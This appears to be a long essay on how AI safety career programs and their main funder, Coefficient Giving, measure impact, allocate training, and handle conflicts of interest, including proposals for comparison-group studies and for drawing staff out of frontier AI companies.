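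AI Safety Camp, a part-time program in which small teams try research projects, hired Arb Research to evaluate it. Arb's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp* concludes that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp reported a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. That looks cheaper than BlueDot at an effect of 10%, but the evaluators warned that the camp attracts people who are already interested and might not have needed it. Holton and Yagudin, who wrote the assessment, disclosed that Arb's directors had attended the camp.

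### Putting a dollar value on a career change

Another team at Coefficient Giving goes further and estimates the social benefit of each dollar it spends on careers. The team has a separate budget from the capacity-building team and funds career programs for many causes, including global health and animal welfare. Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reports that the team received 474 applications and awarded $13,075,301 to 28 organizations. The team expects each dollar to create about $5,500 of social benefit.

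That average covers about 85% of the money, or $11.1 million. Taken literally, it implies that these grants will produce $61 billion in benefits. The team calls its estimates "early and uncertain."

Estimates of this kind must multiply the number of career changes by the share the program caused and by the value of each new career. If a program caused 5% of the changes instead of an assumed 20%, a return of $5,500 falls to $1,375. The team can use the dollar figure to compare a fellowship for health economists with an adviser for climate professionals, but the figure still depends on an uncertain estimate of how many people would have changed careers without the program.

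In AI safety, the value of a career is even harder to estimate than what led the person into it. A health program can count deaths prevented, but nobody can observe a catastrophe that a researcher helped to avoid. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* instead measures quality-adjusted research years per $1 million. It estimates that student groups and undergraduate research stipends are much more cost-effective than the Atlas Fellowship, and that they compare favorably with paying a talented scientist or doctoral student directly. The models are meant only to support decisions, and they rely on guesses about what students would have done without the programs.

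Coefficient Giving found that applicants to the careers fund varied widely in how they monitored their results, and it is considering a project to set clearer standards. One of the 28 grants directly funds measurement at a fellowship that places young economists in the governments of poorer countries.

### What programs publish

Monitoring is no better in AI safety. Thomas-Walters audited 17 programs, including MATS, BlueDot, SPAR, Pathfinder, Astra, ERA, Horizon and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI to find the programs' published claims, then checked every figure against the live web page.

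| What the program publishes | Programs, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| A response rate for its outcome survey | 2 |
| Caveats beside its main figure | 2 |

Programs that discuss what participants would have done without them rely on asking the participants, as MATS does in its alumni surveys. Some of the best results appear in promotional material, where readers are least able to check them. LASR Labs, a research program in London, reports only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a European policy fellowship, gives its figure of 70% in an appeal for donations, though it includes the underlying counts (58 of 83).

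Thomas-Walters also noticed that AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, had published a full outside assessment while much richer programs had not. Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp had commissioned the assessment because it was struggling to raise money. If he is right, funders are partly responsible for the lack of evidence, since programs they already trust have little reason to pay for a study that might embarrass them. Kairos raised $50 million on a record that included what it called a "shallow retrospective."

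According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has done several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never shared them. He argued that its staff might assess that impact better than outside evaluators, because few people have the expertise to judge safety research. Other commenters answered that knowing a lot about AI safety doesn't make someone good at measuring impact, and that outsiders can't check or improve an analysis they haven't seen.

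The funder's staff can do careful work, as Cotra showed when she called people whose careers 80,000 Hours claimed to have changed. 80,000 Hours published what it learned from her calls, so other programs could learn from its mistake, but the MATS investigations remain unpublished. Publishing them with individual fellows' details removed would take little work compared with the studies themselves.

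### Following the people who were turned away

Every program in the audit scores its applicants, rejects most of them, and has their contact details, so it could look up what happened to the people it rejected. This alone would be informative, even though admitted applicants are usually stronger. If the rejected applicants did just as well, that would suggest the program made little difference.

Comparing applicants with similar scores is better. In the hypothetical fellowship at the start, 60% of the strong candidates entered the field whether or not they were admitted, so comparing strong fellows with strong candidates who were rejected would have shown that the program had no effect on whether they entered the field. Real organizers can't be certain who is strong, but they can compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed, which economists call a regression discontinuity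 design.

Suppose a program admits everyone who scores at least 70. Two years later, 47% of people who scored between 70 and 75 work in the field, compared with 30% of those who scored between 65 and 70. Some of this 17-percentage-point gap would exist without the program, because slightly better applicants have slightly better careers. If the share working in the field rises by one percentage point for each extra point of score on both sides of the cutoff, the five-point difference in average scores accounts for five percentage points of the gap. The other 12 are the program's effect on people near the cutoff.

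Education researchers often use this method. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2024) compares barely admitted and barely rejected applicants at all 35 public universities in Texas. Students who just got in were 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree and eventually earned 8% more. In *Breaking Ties*, Abdulkadiroglu, Angrist and Narita used cutoffs and lotteries to study New York City schools. They found that top-rated schools improved mathematics scores and graduation rates, but by less than simple comparisons suggested. They called the selection bias "egregious" for top-rated schools that choose their pupils. AI safety fellowships also choose their participants carefully, so their placement rates could easily be just as misleading.

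The method works only if people on either side of the cutoff are nearly alike, and there is some evidence that they would be. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who later reassessed 60 junior AI safety researchers. The two who had done best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average."

She proposes checking whether each applicant works full time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Most of this is visible on LinkedIn or in conference proceedings, so no survey is needed. A program would still need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use their scores for research. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and applicants that could make tracking easier. People can opt out, so its users would have to check whether those who opt out differ from those who stay.

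MATS shows why the choice of cutoff matters. It uses a score to decide who reaches the last stage, but its own analysis finds that streams almost never rank applicants whose scores are in the lowest tenths of that stage. Applicants just above the cutoff therefore have almost no chance of a place, like those just below it, so comparing the two groups would reveal nothing about the fellowship. A better comparison is between the last people to receive offers from a stream and the first people on its waiting list.

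In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on waiting lists. If 80% of the people with offers and 60% of those on waiting lists later worked in the field, a study comparing the two groups would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 70% of those on waiting lists did, the study would need about 290 people in each group for the same chance. Smaller programs would have to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends, although a pooled study couldn't show which program worked best.

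Many rejected applicants join another fellowship. If MATS rejects someone who then joins Astra, the study measures how much better MATS is than Astra rather than how much better it is than no fellowship. That could help Coefficient Giving decide how to divide its money between the two programs, but it would understate the benefit of funding both.

An organizer at ML4Good, which runs AI safety boot camps, raised the more basic objection that a study of people near the cutoff would miss the participants with the most impact. In a cohort of 15, the organizer said, the best three often seem to have more impact than the other 12 combined. When another commenter suggested that one person in a cohort of 60 might contribute about half of its impact, Thomas-Walters answered that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for getting a job, but less so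 for founding an organization, where an outstanding person may still need to meet the right colleagues. She agreed that her design would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60 but couldn't show whether a program should exist.

Even a paid survey would be cheap. One commenter suggested offering rejected applicants $50 each to report what they are doing now. Paying 500 people would cost $25,000, about 0.1% of BlueDot's 2025 grant. To learn whether fellows take jobs that others would have filled, researchers could also ask employers, when they hire a fellow, what they would have done if that fellow had not applied.

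### Choosing by lottery

Admitting applicants by lottery gives the clearest evidence of a program's effect, because chance alone decides who gets in. No AI safety program in the audit has published results from a lottery, but Animal Advocacy Careers, a career program for animal advocates, has run two. Its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes randomized trials of a one-hour advising call and a nine-week online course. Half of the applicants got the service, and the other half got an email apologizing that none was available. All of them received a survey six months after they applied.

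| | Advising call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Offered the service | 68 | 161 |
| Used it | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth of the course, and 42 finished it |

Animal Advocacy Careers saw tentative signs that both services helped, though neither seemed to change people's attitudes. It guessed that the call did slightly more for each person and that the course was slightly better value, since it cost about 30% as much per applicant. Another research group, Rethink Priorities, reanalyzed the data with different methods and found effects about as large, but none was statistically significant.

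In the trials, applicants who had been turned away were less likely to answer the later survey than those who had been accepted, so the groups that replied were no longer comparable, even though they had been assigned at random. The staff therefore also looked up participants' jobs on LinkedIn, which didn't require a reply. The results looked promising, but 7.5 to 13 months is a short time in which to change careers.

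These studies were small and their results uncertain, but they show that a career program can randomize its applicants without much money. Open Philanthropy had given Animal Advocacy Careers more than $430,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki's *Animal Advocacy Careers*, so it had an example among its own grantees.

Kidd gave several reasons why MATS doesn't do the same. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best mentors want only the best applicants. Weaker fellows would waste scarce mentor time when AI may leave only a few years for the work. The most important results, such as new organizations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear. He added that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, and doesn't claim that all of them would otherwise have stayed out.

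His last point is a reason to measure speed rather than skip measurement. In MATS's 2024 survey, 10% of alumni thought the program had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. A comparison group would show whether fellows do publish or find jobs sooner. Even if results take 18 months, a program that expects to run for several more years can still use them.

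The objection about mentors is stronger, but it applies mainly to a lottery for every place. MATS could fill most of its places in the usual way and fill the last 26 by lottery from 52 people whom mentors had already judged acceptable and about equally good, so no mentor would have to take someone they didn't want. Applicants would know the rules in advance, and a commenter suggested giving those who missed out a certificate saying that they had been selected and lost only in the draw. MATS now runs three programs a year, so after one year 78 people would have been admitted by lottery and 78 turned away, about the number needed in each group to detect a difference between 80% and 60%.

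## Deciding which people and skills the field gets

A study of the kind Thomas-Walters proposes could show that a fellowship adds people to AI safety, but not whether the field needs more people like them. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical AI safety grew from about 300 full-time workers in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while non-technical work grew from about 100 to 500. Training is much less evenly split. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation estimate that programs will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only around 300 fellows for other work.

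### Too many junior researchers

Technical jobs grew by about 26% a year between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, there would be roughly 160 new ones in 2026. Even if the technical workforce doubled in one year, there would be 600 new jobs for 2,000 research fellows. Non-technical jobs grew by about 71% a year. At that rate, there would be around 350 new ones in 2026, slightly more than the 300 fellows training for them.

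The comparison is rough because some research fellows study policy and will compete for non-technical jobs, some attend two programs in a year, and some are students who aren't looking for work yet. But most of the 2,000 are unlikely to get a research job soon. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* describes trained candidates who keep applying until they run out of options, then leave the field because they need an income.

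According to 80,000 Hours, the field is still short of senior people who can supervise, so experienced staff sometimes have to manage others when they would be more useful doing something else. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds that routes into policy are weaker than routes into technical research.

Grantmakers are scarce too. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker guessed in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people in the world investigate AI safety grants full time. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. If those people had to distribute $1 billion, each would handle an average of $17 million to $33 million. That spring, Coefficient Giving extended a deadline for grantmaking jobs because too few people had applied.

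One commenter on the job announcement was tired of organizations saying they desperately need people, then turning away nearly all of the thousands of clever people who apply. A Coefficient Giving manager replied that the funder had hired several good grantmakers straight from university, but could take only so many without more experienced managers. Recruiting more graduates therefore won't fix the part of the grantmaker shortage that comes from a shortage of managers.

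Prestige explains some of the mismatch. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers produce work they can show to employers and are more likely to appear on podcasts or speak at conferences. A grantmaker who finds an excellent project has nothing comparable to put on a CV. Most participants in Kairos's Pathfinder Fellowship have since pursued research roles, even though running a student group had prepared them well for field-building.

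The way fellowships work probably adds to it. Mentors are mostly researchers, many of them volunteers, and they offer projects they want done. A fellow who helps with a paper makes up for some of the time the mentor spends, but a researcher has little reason to teach someone to run an office. Papers are also easy to count, so a research fellowship can list its fellows' publications when it applies for another grant. It is hard to show how much faster a team worked because it had a competent manager.

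In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argues that low status drives potential founders and field-builders out of AI safety, and that the field should deliberately raise their status. He acknowledges a conflict of interest because he is a founder and field-builder himself. A commenter on the post agreed that more people should start organizations but found Kidd's arguments "really quite weak." The commenter thought the best organizations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good understanding of the problems. If that is right, funders shouldn't treat founding as a separate track for people who aren't interested in research.

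A funder could correct some of the imbalance cheaply. At the stipend MATS offered in summer 2026, 200 placements in operations, management or grantmaking would cost $3 million plus housing, and the fellows would not need the $12,000 that MATS gives each researcher for computing. But they would need supervisors, so it might be better to hire experienced managers from other industries first. Forty managers, each supervising five people, would be enough for 200 juniors. At $250,000 each, they would cost $10 million a year, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Some would fail if they didn't understand the research, so they would need a few months to learn about it.

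### A narrow intake

When the Coefficient Giving manager named four grantmakers whom the funder had hired young, another commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but other parts of the pipeline also look concentrated in a few places. MATS began at Stanford, and it now operates in Berkeley, as do Constellation and Astra. Most of the top 100 American universities still have no AI safety student group, and neither do many universities outside the top 100.

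The evidence on gender is better. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* gives the number of men and women who applied to four cohorts and the share who met the mentors' standard.

| MATS cohort | Women as a share of applicants who gave their gender | Men who met the standard | Women who met the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 24% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 27% | 7.0% | 5.3% |
| 9 | 29% | 9.3% | 10.2% |
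| 10 (summer 2026) | 31% | 8.3% | 7.0% |

Over the four cohorts, 8.2% of men and 7.8% of women met the standard, so selection explains very little of the gap between men and women at MATS. Most of the gap comes from who applies. A program that wanted more women would do better to spend money on outreach than on redesigning its interviews. The data omits nearly 40% of the summer 2026 applicants, and the racial groups are too small to compare.

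In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, the education table shows applicants becoming more credentialed for most of the period, although the commentary says the pool is slowly becoming less so. Between cohorts 6 and 9, the share of applicants at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, and the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%. The doctoral share then dropped to 8% in summer 2026, but the categories for that cohort add up to only 75%, so the drop may come from a change in how MATS recorded degrees.

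Neither analysis covers applicants' countries or universities, the information critics of a narrow intake would most want. MATS could easily add both, since applicants already have to describe their education.

Elite universities have many talented people, and a small field benefits when they know each other. A funder with too few staff will also naturally rely on people it trusts. But this reliance becomes a bigger problem as Coefficient Giving does more headhunting. It closed an open call for AI governance proposals so that its staff could spend more time designing projects and finding founders for them. These projects may well be better, but a grantmaker looking for a founder will probably start with people she has met, whereas anyone could answer the open call.

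CDTF, BlueDot's transition grants and Horizon are all open to people later in their careers. Coefficient Giving also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. It approved the grant 12 days after first discussing it. The grant brings in people from outside effective altruism, but Fields Medal winners and their colleagues are also an elite group.

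For many mid-career professionals, the main obstacle is money. A software engineer who earns $200,000 a year gives up about $46,000 in salary to spend 12 weeks at MATS, and the stipend replaces $15,000 of it. Paying 50 such fellows the remaining $31,000 each would cost about $1.6 million per cohort. Younger fellows might resent the difference in pay, and some of the engineers would have come anyway. But the field is short of experienced people, and $31,000 is a modest amount to spend to recruit one who stays.

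Researchers who already study AI safety at universities may be easier to recruit. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers grew from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a known link to a safety organization or funder on the project's list. The usual programs had apparently not reached the people who wrote the other 804.

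Some of those papers may have little to do with catastrophic risk, because the model classified them by their titles and abstracts. But a grantmaker could read the best 200 in a few weeks and write to their authors. Giving 100 of the research groups $50,000 each would cost $5 million. The analysis recommends helping existing researchers do better and more relevant work over simply increasing their number.

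### Dependence on one funder

The same analysis found that 120 safety papers credited Open Philanthropy, while the next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, had ten. The 120 are about 5% of the safety papers, so most academics who publish on the subject don't seem to depend on Open Philanthropy. But Coefficient Giving may well have paid to train people who want to work at safety nonprofits, and it may also pay their salaries. The analysis itself received a grant from BlueDot, which Coefficient Giving supports.

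In the online discussion about money for young researchers, the critic who warned people not to quit their jobs for a one-year grant also thought Open Philanthropy avoided projects that might make it or Dustin Moskovitz look weird, or that might lose them political allies. In the critic's account, nobody would tell grantees to keep quiet, but those who didn't take the hint would see their funding shrink or stop. If so, ambitious young people would learn which opinions to avoid long before they applied for anything.

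This is speculation, and the critic said so about part of it. The critic's organization could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, which gave the critic inside knowledge and a grievance. Another participant doubted that the restrictions went beyond right-wing projects and the rationality community, a movement centered on LessWrong. The critic replied that Open Philanthropy had also withdrawn from work on whether AI systems can suffer, and on the suffering of wild animals and invertebrates.

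Some of the critic's specific claims have proved more accurate than others. SPARC and FABRIC lost their funding. The critic also guessed, with much uncertainty, that Redwood Research couldn't get a grant. Redwood's chief executive disagreed at the time, and Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood. The critic believed policy groups risked losing their funding if they worked with people on the right. But Horizon, which Good Ventures has funded, has placed more fellows with Republicans in Congress than with Democrats.

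The former grantmaker who estimated the number of grantmakers gives a more moderate account. He writes that funders sometimes firmly prefer not to fund things their staff would like to support. This was not a huge problem for him at Coefficient Giving, but he knew others who had found it much harder. His account supports the claim that donors' preferences limit what gets funded, but it doesn't show that researchers censor themselves. Self-censorship would be hard to detect because a researcher who drops an idea to protect her career never submits it. An anonymous survey could ask grantees whether they had avoided a topic or public criticism because of a funder, and would probably cost less than $100,000.

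New donors may help. Coefficient Giving made about three quarters of the 2025 grants from the four largest funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. On its forecasts for 2026, that share would fall to about 60%, assuming the two smallest of the four give as much as before. But more donors don't guarantee more independent decisions. Coefficient Giving also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of them with billions to give. If its staff dislike an applicant, several donors could turn that applicant down at once.

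Donors from the AI industry would also have conflicts of interest. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff may soon have a lot of money to give away. A researcher who relied on these donors might hesitate to criticize those companies, whether or not the donors wanted her to hold back.

Coefficient Giving could reduce its influence by giving some of its money to people whose decisions it doesn't review. Manifund, an online funding platform, already gives "regrantors" their own budgets to spend independently, and makes everything public. If Coefficient Giving gave 25 regrantors $2 million each, it would spend $50 million, or 5% of this year's expected commitments. Some of the grants would be bad, and a few would embarrass it. Regrantors who wanted another budget might still try to please it, so it should appoint them for several years at a time.

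It could also publish a list of subjects it won't fund. That would cost almost nothing and save applicants time, though it might annoy people who work on those subjects and draw attention to Moskovitz's preferences. One participant in the discussion suggested he give money to researchers anonymously instead. This would protect his reputation only while the secret lasted, and the reporting on Horizon shows how bad hidden funding can look once journalists find it.

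### Staffing the frontier labs

Some of the people whose training Coefficient Giving funds go to work for the companies that build the most powerful AI. Critics used to worry mainly that these people would make AI more capable. Now they also question whether people on the companies' safety teams are doing any good.

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) makes the case for joining a safety team. Researchers inside a company can use stronger models, more computing power and information that outsiders don't have. They can help protect models from theft and design the rules for releasing new systems. A responsible company may also influence its competitors. 80,000 Hours thinks Anthropic's 2023 policy on when to develop and release more dangerous models led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones.

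The case against working at an AI company is that nearly any useful work helps the company. Alignment research can make a model more reliable and therefore easier to sell, which brings in money for the next one. Employees may also come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, or stay too long because of the pay. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it. 80,000 Hours concludes that some of these jobs are among the best available and others could be extremely harmful. It last revised this advice substantially in August 2024, when it still thought powerful, general AI might be decades away.

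The argument became much more public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Others had left AI companies with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his view (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

Two days later, Benton (2026) explained his own departure in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. He wrote that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. Many of his former colleagues, he wrote, were "terrified by the risks of the systems they are building" but felt trapped, because they thought less careful people would replace them if they stopped. Benton was moving to METR, an independent organization that assesses AI systems. He thought governments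 wouldn't restrain the companies while nobody outside could see what was happening, and he wanted to show that independent checks were possible.

On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, called on safety-minded staff to leave frontier AI companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, admits there are real reasons to stay, especially access to inside information and resources. But he thinks the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of getting the next model out more easily. He says he ignored warnings about his own field for years because he loved the work, and he suspects others are doing the same.

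Bengio has an interest in the outcome. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and his letter invites readers to join efforts like it. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work, so he can offer some of those readers an alternative.

His argument is strongest for people whose work doesn't need to happen inside a company. Someone who investigates accidents or tests models for dangerous abilities is more credible without a salary and shares from the company that made the models. The argument is weaker for someone who trains a frontier model to be honest, because an outsider usually can't do that. If only people who do this kind of training took Bengio's advice, the companies would probably keep racing with worse safety teams. The response to Coxon also shows that at least some employees can speak openly without resigning.

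A funder can't decide where the people it trains will work, but it can stop making frontier AI companies the easiest option. At 360 fellows a year, Coefficient Giving's current grant to MATS comes to about $33,000 per fellow. A company that hires a fellow benefits from that training without paying for it. MATS could ask companies to repay the $33,000 for each alum they hire, and use the money for placements elsewhere. The companies could easily afford it, but MATS would earn more by sending people to them. Putting the payments into a separate fund would avoid that problem.

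### Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving has started trying to draw people out of frontier AI companies. Its leaders think that many people, especially staff at those companies, could do more good by starting their own projects. Its Project Tailwind is a public call for "philanthropic founders" who want to build something socially useful that markets won't provide, and it offers a bounty for referring successful founders. Coefficient Giving is also recruiting talent scouts, approaching people directly, and holding pitch days and workshops with other organizations.

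The project compares AI with older industries. Aviation has accident investigators and authorities that certify aircraft, and finance has independent auditors, but until recently AI had nothing similar. Coefficient Giving's governance staff have listed other gaps, including ways to verify international agreements on AI, better systems for reporting incidents, and software that would make it harder to steal a model. They say they rarely receive good applications for this kind of work.

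Project Tailwind's appeal to lab employees is narrower than Bengio's, since it is aimed at the few who could run an organization. It could also help with the surplus of junior researchers, because a senior engineer who leaves a lab to found a nonprofit can supervise people who would otherwise have no one to work for. She would probably also have some credibility outside AI safety. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* notes that former lab employees generally find it easy to raise venture capital and that many kinds of people respect their opinions. It adds that a serious accident involving AI could damage the reputation of anyone who had worked at a lab.

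Pay will be a problem because no charity can match shares in a company whose value is rising quickly, although Coefficient Giving already encourages its grantees to budget for higher salaries. If it backed 20 new organizations with ten staff each, at an average cost of $300,000 per person, they would cost $60 million a year, or 6% of its expected commitments for 2026. It could also promise each founder a year's salary if the project failed. That would cost $6 million if every project failed and founders earned the same average. The promise would matter most to people with families or mortgages, who are more common among senior staff than among recent graduates.

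A founder could also go on to build another frontier lab. Project Tailwind looks for people who care more about solving problems than about making money, but OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. Coefficient Giving could require grantees to agree not to train frontier models and to get its consent before becoming a company. A good founder with no such plans would lose little by agreeing.

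The project also has a conflict of interest. Moskovitz has invested in Anthropic, and some of the organizations Project Tailwind is meant to create would audit AI companies or investigate their accidents. His promise to give any profit to philanthropy removes the personal gain, but a higher share price would still mean more money for the causes he supports. An auditor of Anthropic should therefore get most of its money from donors with no stake in the company, even if that delays its launch.
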